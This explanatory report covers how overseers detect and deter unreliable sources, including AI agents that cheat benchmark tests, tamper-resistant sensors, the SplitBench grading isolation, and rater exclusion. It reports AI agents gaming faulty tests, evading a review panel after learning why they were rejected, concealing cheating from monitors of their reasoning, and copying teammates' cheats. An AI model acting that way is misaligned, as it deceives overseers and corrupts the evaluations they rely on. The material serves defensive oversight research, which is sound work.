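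The researchers then allowed the models to cheat, to see how well reviewers could detect it. A panel of three language models that saw only the submitted code and the reported score missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases, or 6.5%. Three of those 33 were disputed and set aside. Reviewers given the full record of the agent's work caught 21 of the remaining 30 and missed nine.

In the hardest test, the researchers told the agents to avoid detection and gave them up to five attempts at each task. Agents that learned why the panel had rejected them, and kept a history of their attempts, eventually escaped detection in 40.5% of cases, compared with 20.3% for agents told only that they had been rejected. It's unclear how much of the difference came from the explanations and how much from the history.

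A panel of different models reviewed the same evidence for the 56 undetected cases but added little, passing 44 of them. Rerunning the submissions on data that the agents had not seen exposed 51 of the 56. This comparison somewhat favours the reruns, because the researchers also used them to decide which cases counted as cheating. Reruns alone were not sufficient. In the earlier test with 505 cases, 38 passed the rerun and 33 passed the panel. The two checks seem to work best together because they use different evidence.

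### Using independent physical principles

Another thermometer adds little protection if the same heater can warm it. A better choice is an instrument that works differently and that the same person or system can't easily influence. In a sealed tank of gas, for example, pressure rises with temperature. An engineer can check the thermometer against a pressure gauge and against how much electricity the tank's heater uses. To fake a temperature, an attacker would have to change all three readings consistently.

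This protection disappears if all the instruments send their readings through the same computer, because anyone who controls that computer can alter all the readings together. An overseer should therefore count the separate things an attacker would have to control, rather than the number of sensors.

### Signing readings and protecting the sensor

A sensor can attach a digital signature to each reading using a secret key. If someone changes the reading on its way to the overseer, the signature becomes invalid. If the signed message includes a counter, the overseer can also detect when someone resends an old reading or leaves one out. But a valid signature shows only that the reading came from the sensor, not that it is accurate. For example, if someone holds a heater next to a thermometer, the thermometer may report 35 °C with a valid signature.

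The key also has to stay inside the sensor. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes three kinds of physical protection. Seals and coatings show visible traces when someone breaks them, and strong casings are hard to get into. Active systems monitor signs such as vibration or light and usually erase the secret key when they detect an intrusion. An active system that is too sensitive will also erase the keys of sensors that nobody has tampered with, which is a form of false exclusion.

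An overseer can also test whether someone has altered a sensor's behaviour. Inspectors checking compliance with nuclear agreements have to be sure that nobody has modified their radiation detectors to hide a violation. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) proposes running a detector at many random combinations of settings and comparing the results with those from another detector of the same type. Because the settings are random, someone who modifies the detector can't pass the test by preparing for only a few of them. But two unmodified detectors also differ slightly because of manufacturing and wear, so the test has to tolerate these differences without missing real tampering.

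### Keeping measurements out of reach

The strongest protection is to keep the measurement where the AI system can't change it. This is difficult when the system writes software, because the overseer usually has to run the code to test it, and the code can interfere with the test. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the tests in a separate, clean environment and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of its attempts, because the code being tested ran in the same place that produced the verdict.

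Their own system, SplitBench, separates running a test from judging it:

1. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies only the files that the task allows the agent to change into a fresh environment.
2. A trusted program outside that environment sends in the test's inputs without the expected answers.
3. The agent's code runs on these inputs and returns its outputs.
4. The trusted program compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides whether the agent passes.

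For example, in one task the agent has to add a feature to a small programming language so that it can pick out every second letter of a word. The test sends in "abcdef" and checks that the output is "ace". The agent's code may control the whole environment it runs in, but falsely reporting that the test succeeded has no effect, because the code has to return "ace". If the tests are well designed, the only practical way to return all the right answers is to do the task.

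Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to SplitBench, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench and the original graders gave the same verdict on 98.7% of attempts, so the extra security barely changed what the benchmarks measure. The researchers then had AI agents attack the converted tasks with access to all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, such as tests that a wrong program could also pass, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench.

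Isolation therefore protects a measurement from tampering but doesn't make it a good one. Isolation also depends on what the agent can reach while it works. SplitBench can restrict an agent to approved websites but can't control what it does on them. The agent may find a published solution there or remember one from its training.

Most of the 22 tasks that the researchers could not convert needed something other than a set of files, such as a running service, or required the program to reach a certain speed. Physical tasks are harder still, because the overseer can't copy the result into a clean environment. An AI system that controls a building's heating can warm the air around every thermometer without touching any of their software. The overseer can send someone with a separate thermometer to a random room at a random time, but the system must not be able to learn the room in advance.

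## Deciding whom to exclude, and what exclusion costs

When a test flags a rater, judge or sensor as unreliable, the overseer has to decide what to do about it. The flag is often weaker evidence than it looks, because most sources in a typical pool are sound and even a good test wrongly flags some of them.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are bad, and a test is right 95% of the time about both good and bad raters. It flags 95 of the bad raters and 45 of the 900 good ones. An overseer who excludes everyone the test flags removes 140 raters, about a third of whom are good.

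The rarer bad raters are, the more of the flags are false.

| Bad raters in 1,000 | Bad raters flagged | Good raters flagged | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

Whether exclusion is worthwhile also depends on what each mistake costs. If keeping a bad rater costs B and losing a good one costs G, exclusion pays when

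P(bad | flagged) · B > P(good | flagged) · G.

With 100 bad raters, this holds as long as losing a good rater is less than about twice as harmful as keeping a bad one. That is probably true in a large pool of interchangeable workers, but it may not be when only three raters speak a particular language.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Of the 140 raters flagged by the first test, the second would flag about 90 of the bad ones and only two of the good ones, though it would let about five more bad raters through. But a good rater who failed the first test because the answer key was wrong will probably fail again if the second test uses the same key.

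### Alternatives to exclusion

Down-weighting keeps some of the information in a flagged rater's reports. If good raters are right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and bad ones guess, a flagged rater in the example has a 63% chance of being right on the next question. The Dawid-Skene model would give that rater's vote a weight of about 0.5, compared with 2.2 for a rater without a flag. Down-weighting also avoids dismissing anyone over a false alarm. However, five flagged raters who collude can still outvote one honest, unflagged rater.

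Retraining helps people who misunderstood the task but not people who don't care about it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend choosing the remedy by the cause of the inconsistent ratings. The overseer should exclude or down-weight answers that raters give without having an opinion, but should improve the question or the task if raters' opinions shift with the wording or the task confuses them.

Further checks can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters some items a second time to see whether they give the same answer. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The overseer can set aside a flagged rater's reports while the checks run.

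Hettiachchi and colleagues used a gradual rule of this kind. A worker who failed a check got another immediately, and the system blocked the worker only after three failures in a row and a low average score. The ten-question test with a pass mark of eight fails 7% of careful raters by bad luck. Excluding only those who failed it three times in a row would remove 0.03% of careful raters and 84% of guessers.

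### Raising the pass mark

Overseers who know that some sources game a test may want to make the test harder. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) developed the standard model of such gaming. It opens with the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads.

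In the model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and changes the attributes the rule measures only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs, as the spammer does in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Jury wants to classify people by their original attributes.

Suppose a rating company wants raters whose true score, the score they would get without gaming, is at least 80. Gaming costs a rater the equivalent of $1 per point, and passing is worth $10. If the pass mark is 80, raters with true scores between 70 and 80 will game their way to 80 and pass. If the company raises the mark to 90, only raters with true scores above 80 will find it worthwhile to game their way up to it, so the raters who pass are the ones the company wanted.

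But a rater with a true score of 85, who was already good enough for the job, must now spend $5 on gaming to get it. If they refuse to game, they fail. The next table assumes that the true scores of qualified raters are spread evenly between 80 and 100.

| Pass mark | True score above which gamers pass | Qualified raters who fail unless they game | Average cost of passing for a qualified rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
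| 80 | 70 | 0% | $0 |
| 85 | 75 | 25% | $0.63 |
| 90 | 80 | 50% | $2.50 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the figure in the last column the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any threshold that makes an institution more accurate than the ordinary threshold also increases this burden. They suggest the best threshold often lies between the one that ignores gaming and the one that fully offsets it.

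The burden can also fall unevenly. If gaming costs some raters $2 per point, perhaps because they have less free time, those with true scores between 80 and 85 would have to spend at least $10 to reach a mark of 90, so they fail even if they are willing to game. Milli and colleagues show that making an institution's rule more robust widens the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

A better response is to measure something that is hard to fake, such as accuracy on questions that raters can't recognise as tests. Time spent on a task is easy to fake, since a rater can leave the page open and do something else.

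The best rule can be hard to find when the effort needed to gain each point by gaming varies. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for some patterns of effort but prove that the general problem is computationally hard, even to solve approximately. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a locally optimal rule is hard. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, though, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, although their estimate of the effort gaming took spammers was rough.

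### Who is left after several rounds

Repeated exclusion changes the mix of bad sources as well as their number. In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 80 are careful, 16 are careless, and four are careless but can recognise the checks. The careful raters and the four who recognise the checks each have a 93% chance of passing the ten-question test, while the other 16 each have a 5.5% chance.

| Expected number of raters | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
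| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 80 | 74.4 | 69.2 |
| Careless | 16 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Careless but recognise checks | 4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The first round cuts the share of poor raters from 20% to about 6%. But about four-fifths of the poor raters who remain can recognise the checks, compared with a fifth at the start. That proportion rose without any rater learning to recognise them, because the test removed most of the poor raters who couldn't.

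The second round does more harm than good because it removes about five careful raters and only one poor one, and slightly raises the share of raters who can recognise the checks. An overseer who wants to improve the pool further needs a different test, such as expert review of randomly chosen finished work.

Training an AI system can have a similar effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training penalised AI agents when a monitor detected cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

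### Bad raters or real disagreement

Many filters flag people whose answers are unusual, which is risky when the question is a matter of opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets that still included the answers of known spammers. In one, 123 people rated whether conversations were harmful, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

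Fleisig and colleagues used the filters to rank people by reliability, then removed those at the bottom. On the harm ratings, two filters identified spammers best when they removed only 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, no filter did better than treating everyone as honest. Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answers away from those of the real respondents. The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%, although spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups.

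The filters did badly because they were designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers looked like ordinary respondents, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If 70% of people would answer "no" to each question, a spammer who always answers "no" agrees with a random honest person 70% of the time. Two honest people with independent opinions agree only 58% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would score the spammer higher than an honest person.

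The evidence is limited because few datasets keep their spammers' answers and the labels that identify spammers could be wrong, but other work points in the same direction. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. Some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words as their reason but chose different labels, so they had evidently read the post and disagreed about what counts as hateful.

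*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters. In simulations, it could distinguish spam from systematic disagreement, while standard models could misclassify good raters from a minority as bad. It works less well when only a few raters from the minority have rated an item.

A rater who contradicts their own earlier answers is more clearly in error than one who contradicts other people. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who scored the same AI reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which a minority view can't explain. Of 44 cases in which someone gave very different scores to an identical exchange, the researchers attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

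Their best-known result, however, uses a looser measure of inconsistency. In the dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's scores. They counted people with high relative variation as inconsistent, and removing them flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts.

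Those flips probably did not all correct errors. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. One rater might give 95 to both a request for the warning signs of self-harm and a request for methods, while another gives them 20 and 95. The second rater looks inconsistent but is making a sensible distinction. This may also help explain why the "consistent" half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, since scores vary little when a rater puts everything on a theme near the top.

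Some verdicts would also change no matter which raters the overseer removed. In a simulation with panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only raters from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they included only raters from the less consistent half. Comparing these counts with those from randomly chosen halves would show how many changes come from the filter itself.

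Inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, so the data don't support a clean division into good and bad ones either. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted inconsistency well. The typical annotator in this dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than a third of the similar prompts they rated. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by inconsistency produces better reward models.

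The right choice also depends on whether the raters are there to apply the designers' judgments or to represent the public. Coyne describes a third role, supplying evidence about some fact, and recommends separating the questions in a rating task and treating each according to the role raters play in it. An overseer could then ignore a rater's answers about chemistry but keep their answers about what is offensive.

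### Contractors removed for using AI

The dismissals of contractors who rate answers for OpenAI show how exclusion works when the evidence is uncertain. Cox reported in September 2026 that the contractors' employers had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their rating. One contractor called this "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Mercor, which hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

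Other contractors review the work and look for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. They may not use AI detectors, which an internal document describes as unreliable, and they must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Looking at the overall pattern is sensible because each of these signs is common in honest work. An experienced rater may be fast, and someone writing in a second language may repeat safe phrases.

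One dismissed contractor, who admitted using AI, received a letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Since reviewers may not tell raters why they suspect them, a contractor who hadn't used AI would find it hard to answer such a letter.

Nobody outside these companies knows how often the reviewers are wrong, but small error rates matter in a workforce this large. If 500 of 10,000 contractors used AI, and reviewers caught 400 of them while wrongly suspecting 1% of the others, the companies would remove 495 people, 95 of them honest. A contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But people probably post only the most suspicious examples, so this doesn't show how accurate the reviewers are on ordinary work.

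### What to keep secret

Keeping the exclusion rule secret makes some kinds of cheating harder, because a rater who learns they were caught for answering too fast can wait before submitting the next answer. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks and people can work out a rule from its results.

Keeping the rule secret can even increase the overseer's errors. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the overseer's error rate when people respond to their best guess of the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

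In the earlier example, the company sets the pass mark at 90 because it expects raters to game their scores. Suppose it keeps the mark secret, and raters conclude from each other's results that it is 88. Raters with true scores between 78 and 88 game their scores up to 88 and fail. Those between 88 and 90 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. This two-point mistake excludes every qualified rater with a true score below 90, which is half of the qualified raters. If the company had published the mark, all the qualified raters could have passed.

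Keeping the rule secret can also help, in which case the price of opacity is negative. But Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data show that secrecy can especially harm people with few social connections, who have less chance to learn the rule from others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes similar work in which unequal access to information about a rule leads to unfair results.

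The overseer can tell raters the standard, the pass mark and the penalties without revealing which questions are checks. After flagging a rater, the overseer can show them the disputed answers and then retire those questions. This uses up some checks, but it lets the rater point out mistakes in the answer key.

Even an imperfect appeal can reverse many false exclusions. In the example of 140 flagged raters, suppose a second reviewer clears 90% of the 45 good raters and mistakenly clears 10% of the 95 bad ones. About 90 people remain excluded, of whom only four or five are good raters. The share of exclusions that are false falls from 32% to 5%, but the overseer also readmits nine or ten bad raters.

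### Open checks with feedback

A check can also teach people to do better work. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to draw boxes around all the faces in photographs containing up to 14 faces. They scored accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely the boxes matched the correct ones. With no checks, the average was 73.7.

The researchers then turned some of the photographs into visible gold questions. Workers couldn't tell in advance which ones these were, but after submitting one, they saw the correct boxes next to their own, along with any faces they had missed. This raised accuracy to 75.5. None of the other methods in the first experiment, including extra pay for harder photographs and dividing the work into smaller pieces, did better than the original task.

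An improved version raised accuracy to 79.3. It showed workers their running score, paid bonuses for good work, gave extra checks to those who had failed one, and blocked those who kept failing. Regular checks also kept quality steady over time, while quality declined among workers checked only at the start.

Feedback may not explain the whole gain. The improved version excluded some poor workers, and many people left after a few tasks in the versions with visible checks, so the workers who remained may already have been better. All the participants had also qualified for this kind of task beforehand, and a less experienced group might respond differently. The method needs questions with clear correct answers, and workers who have seen a gold question can warn others about it. Still, the gain was large enough that an overseer should consider giving workers feedback before excluding them.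 Feedback also lets workers report faulty gold questions, which they can't do when the checks are hidden.

### Making carelessness unprofitable

A random audit can discourage cheating without catching every cheat. A source that cares only about its own gain has no reason to cheat if

detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating.

For example, a rater who guesses might save $5 worth of effort on each batch. If the chance of detection is 4% per batch, the penalty has to cost the rater more than $125 to deter guessing. Losing a steady, well-paid job would cost far more than that, so the threat of dismissal should work.

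Deterrence fails if the rater has little to lose. If the only penalty is losing the $20 payment for the batch, the chance of detection has to exceed 25%. If the overseer also closes the rater's account but a new one costs $3, the total loss is $23 and the required chance falls only to 22%.

Mistaken penalties also weaken the threat, because they reduce the advantage of being honest. If careful raters have a 1% chance of a penalty per batch and careless ones 4%, careful work lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points. The penalty then has to exceed $167 to outweigh the $5 saving from careless work. At that level, a careful rater expects to lose $1.67 per batch and will want higher pay to make up for it. More accurate audits are therefore better than harsher penalties.

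Trusted audits are expensive, but a few can support honest evaluation across a larger group. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme that arranges student graders in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and each lower layer earns its reward by agreeing with the graders above it. Honest grading at the top gives everyone below a reason to grade honestly, provided the top layer has enough at stake and all the students know which layer they are in.

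Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, propose comparing peer prediction with audits by converting a peer-prediction scheme's performance into an equivalent amount of spot-checking. They point out that earlier measures sometimes gave contradictory results, so an overseer should be cautious about claims that one approach always needs fewer checks.

Audits deter only sources that respond to the penalty. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers wanted to make the model worse, and might accept a small risk of dismissal to do it. An AI system may not respond to a penalty unless its training has taught it to.

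### Rejected work that others can still see

Correctly rejecting bad work may not undo its influence on other sources. Vaid tested this with AI agents solving programming problems. In each problem, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. In team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions.

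An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection label, 59 (34%) cheated anyway. In an earlier experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. One explanation is that the rejected code still shows how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass.

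Early warnings worked better than later corrections. After an honest teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already listed it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

These results come from programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

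When an overseer's agents are similar, excluding a cheater is not enough if its work stays in the shared record. The overseer can withhold new submissions until a reviewer has read them, so that other agents never see the ones that fail. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, but the experiments with fresh agents are encouraging. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not far above the 32% for agents with no such history. The overseer should also repair the faulty test, or the next honest agent will fail it too.
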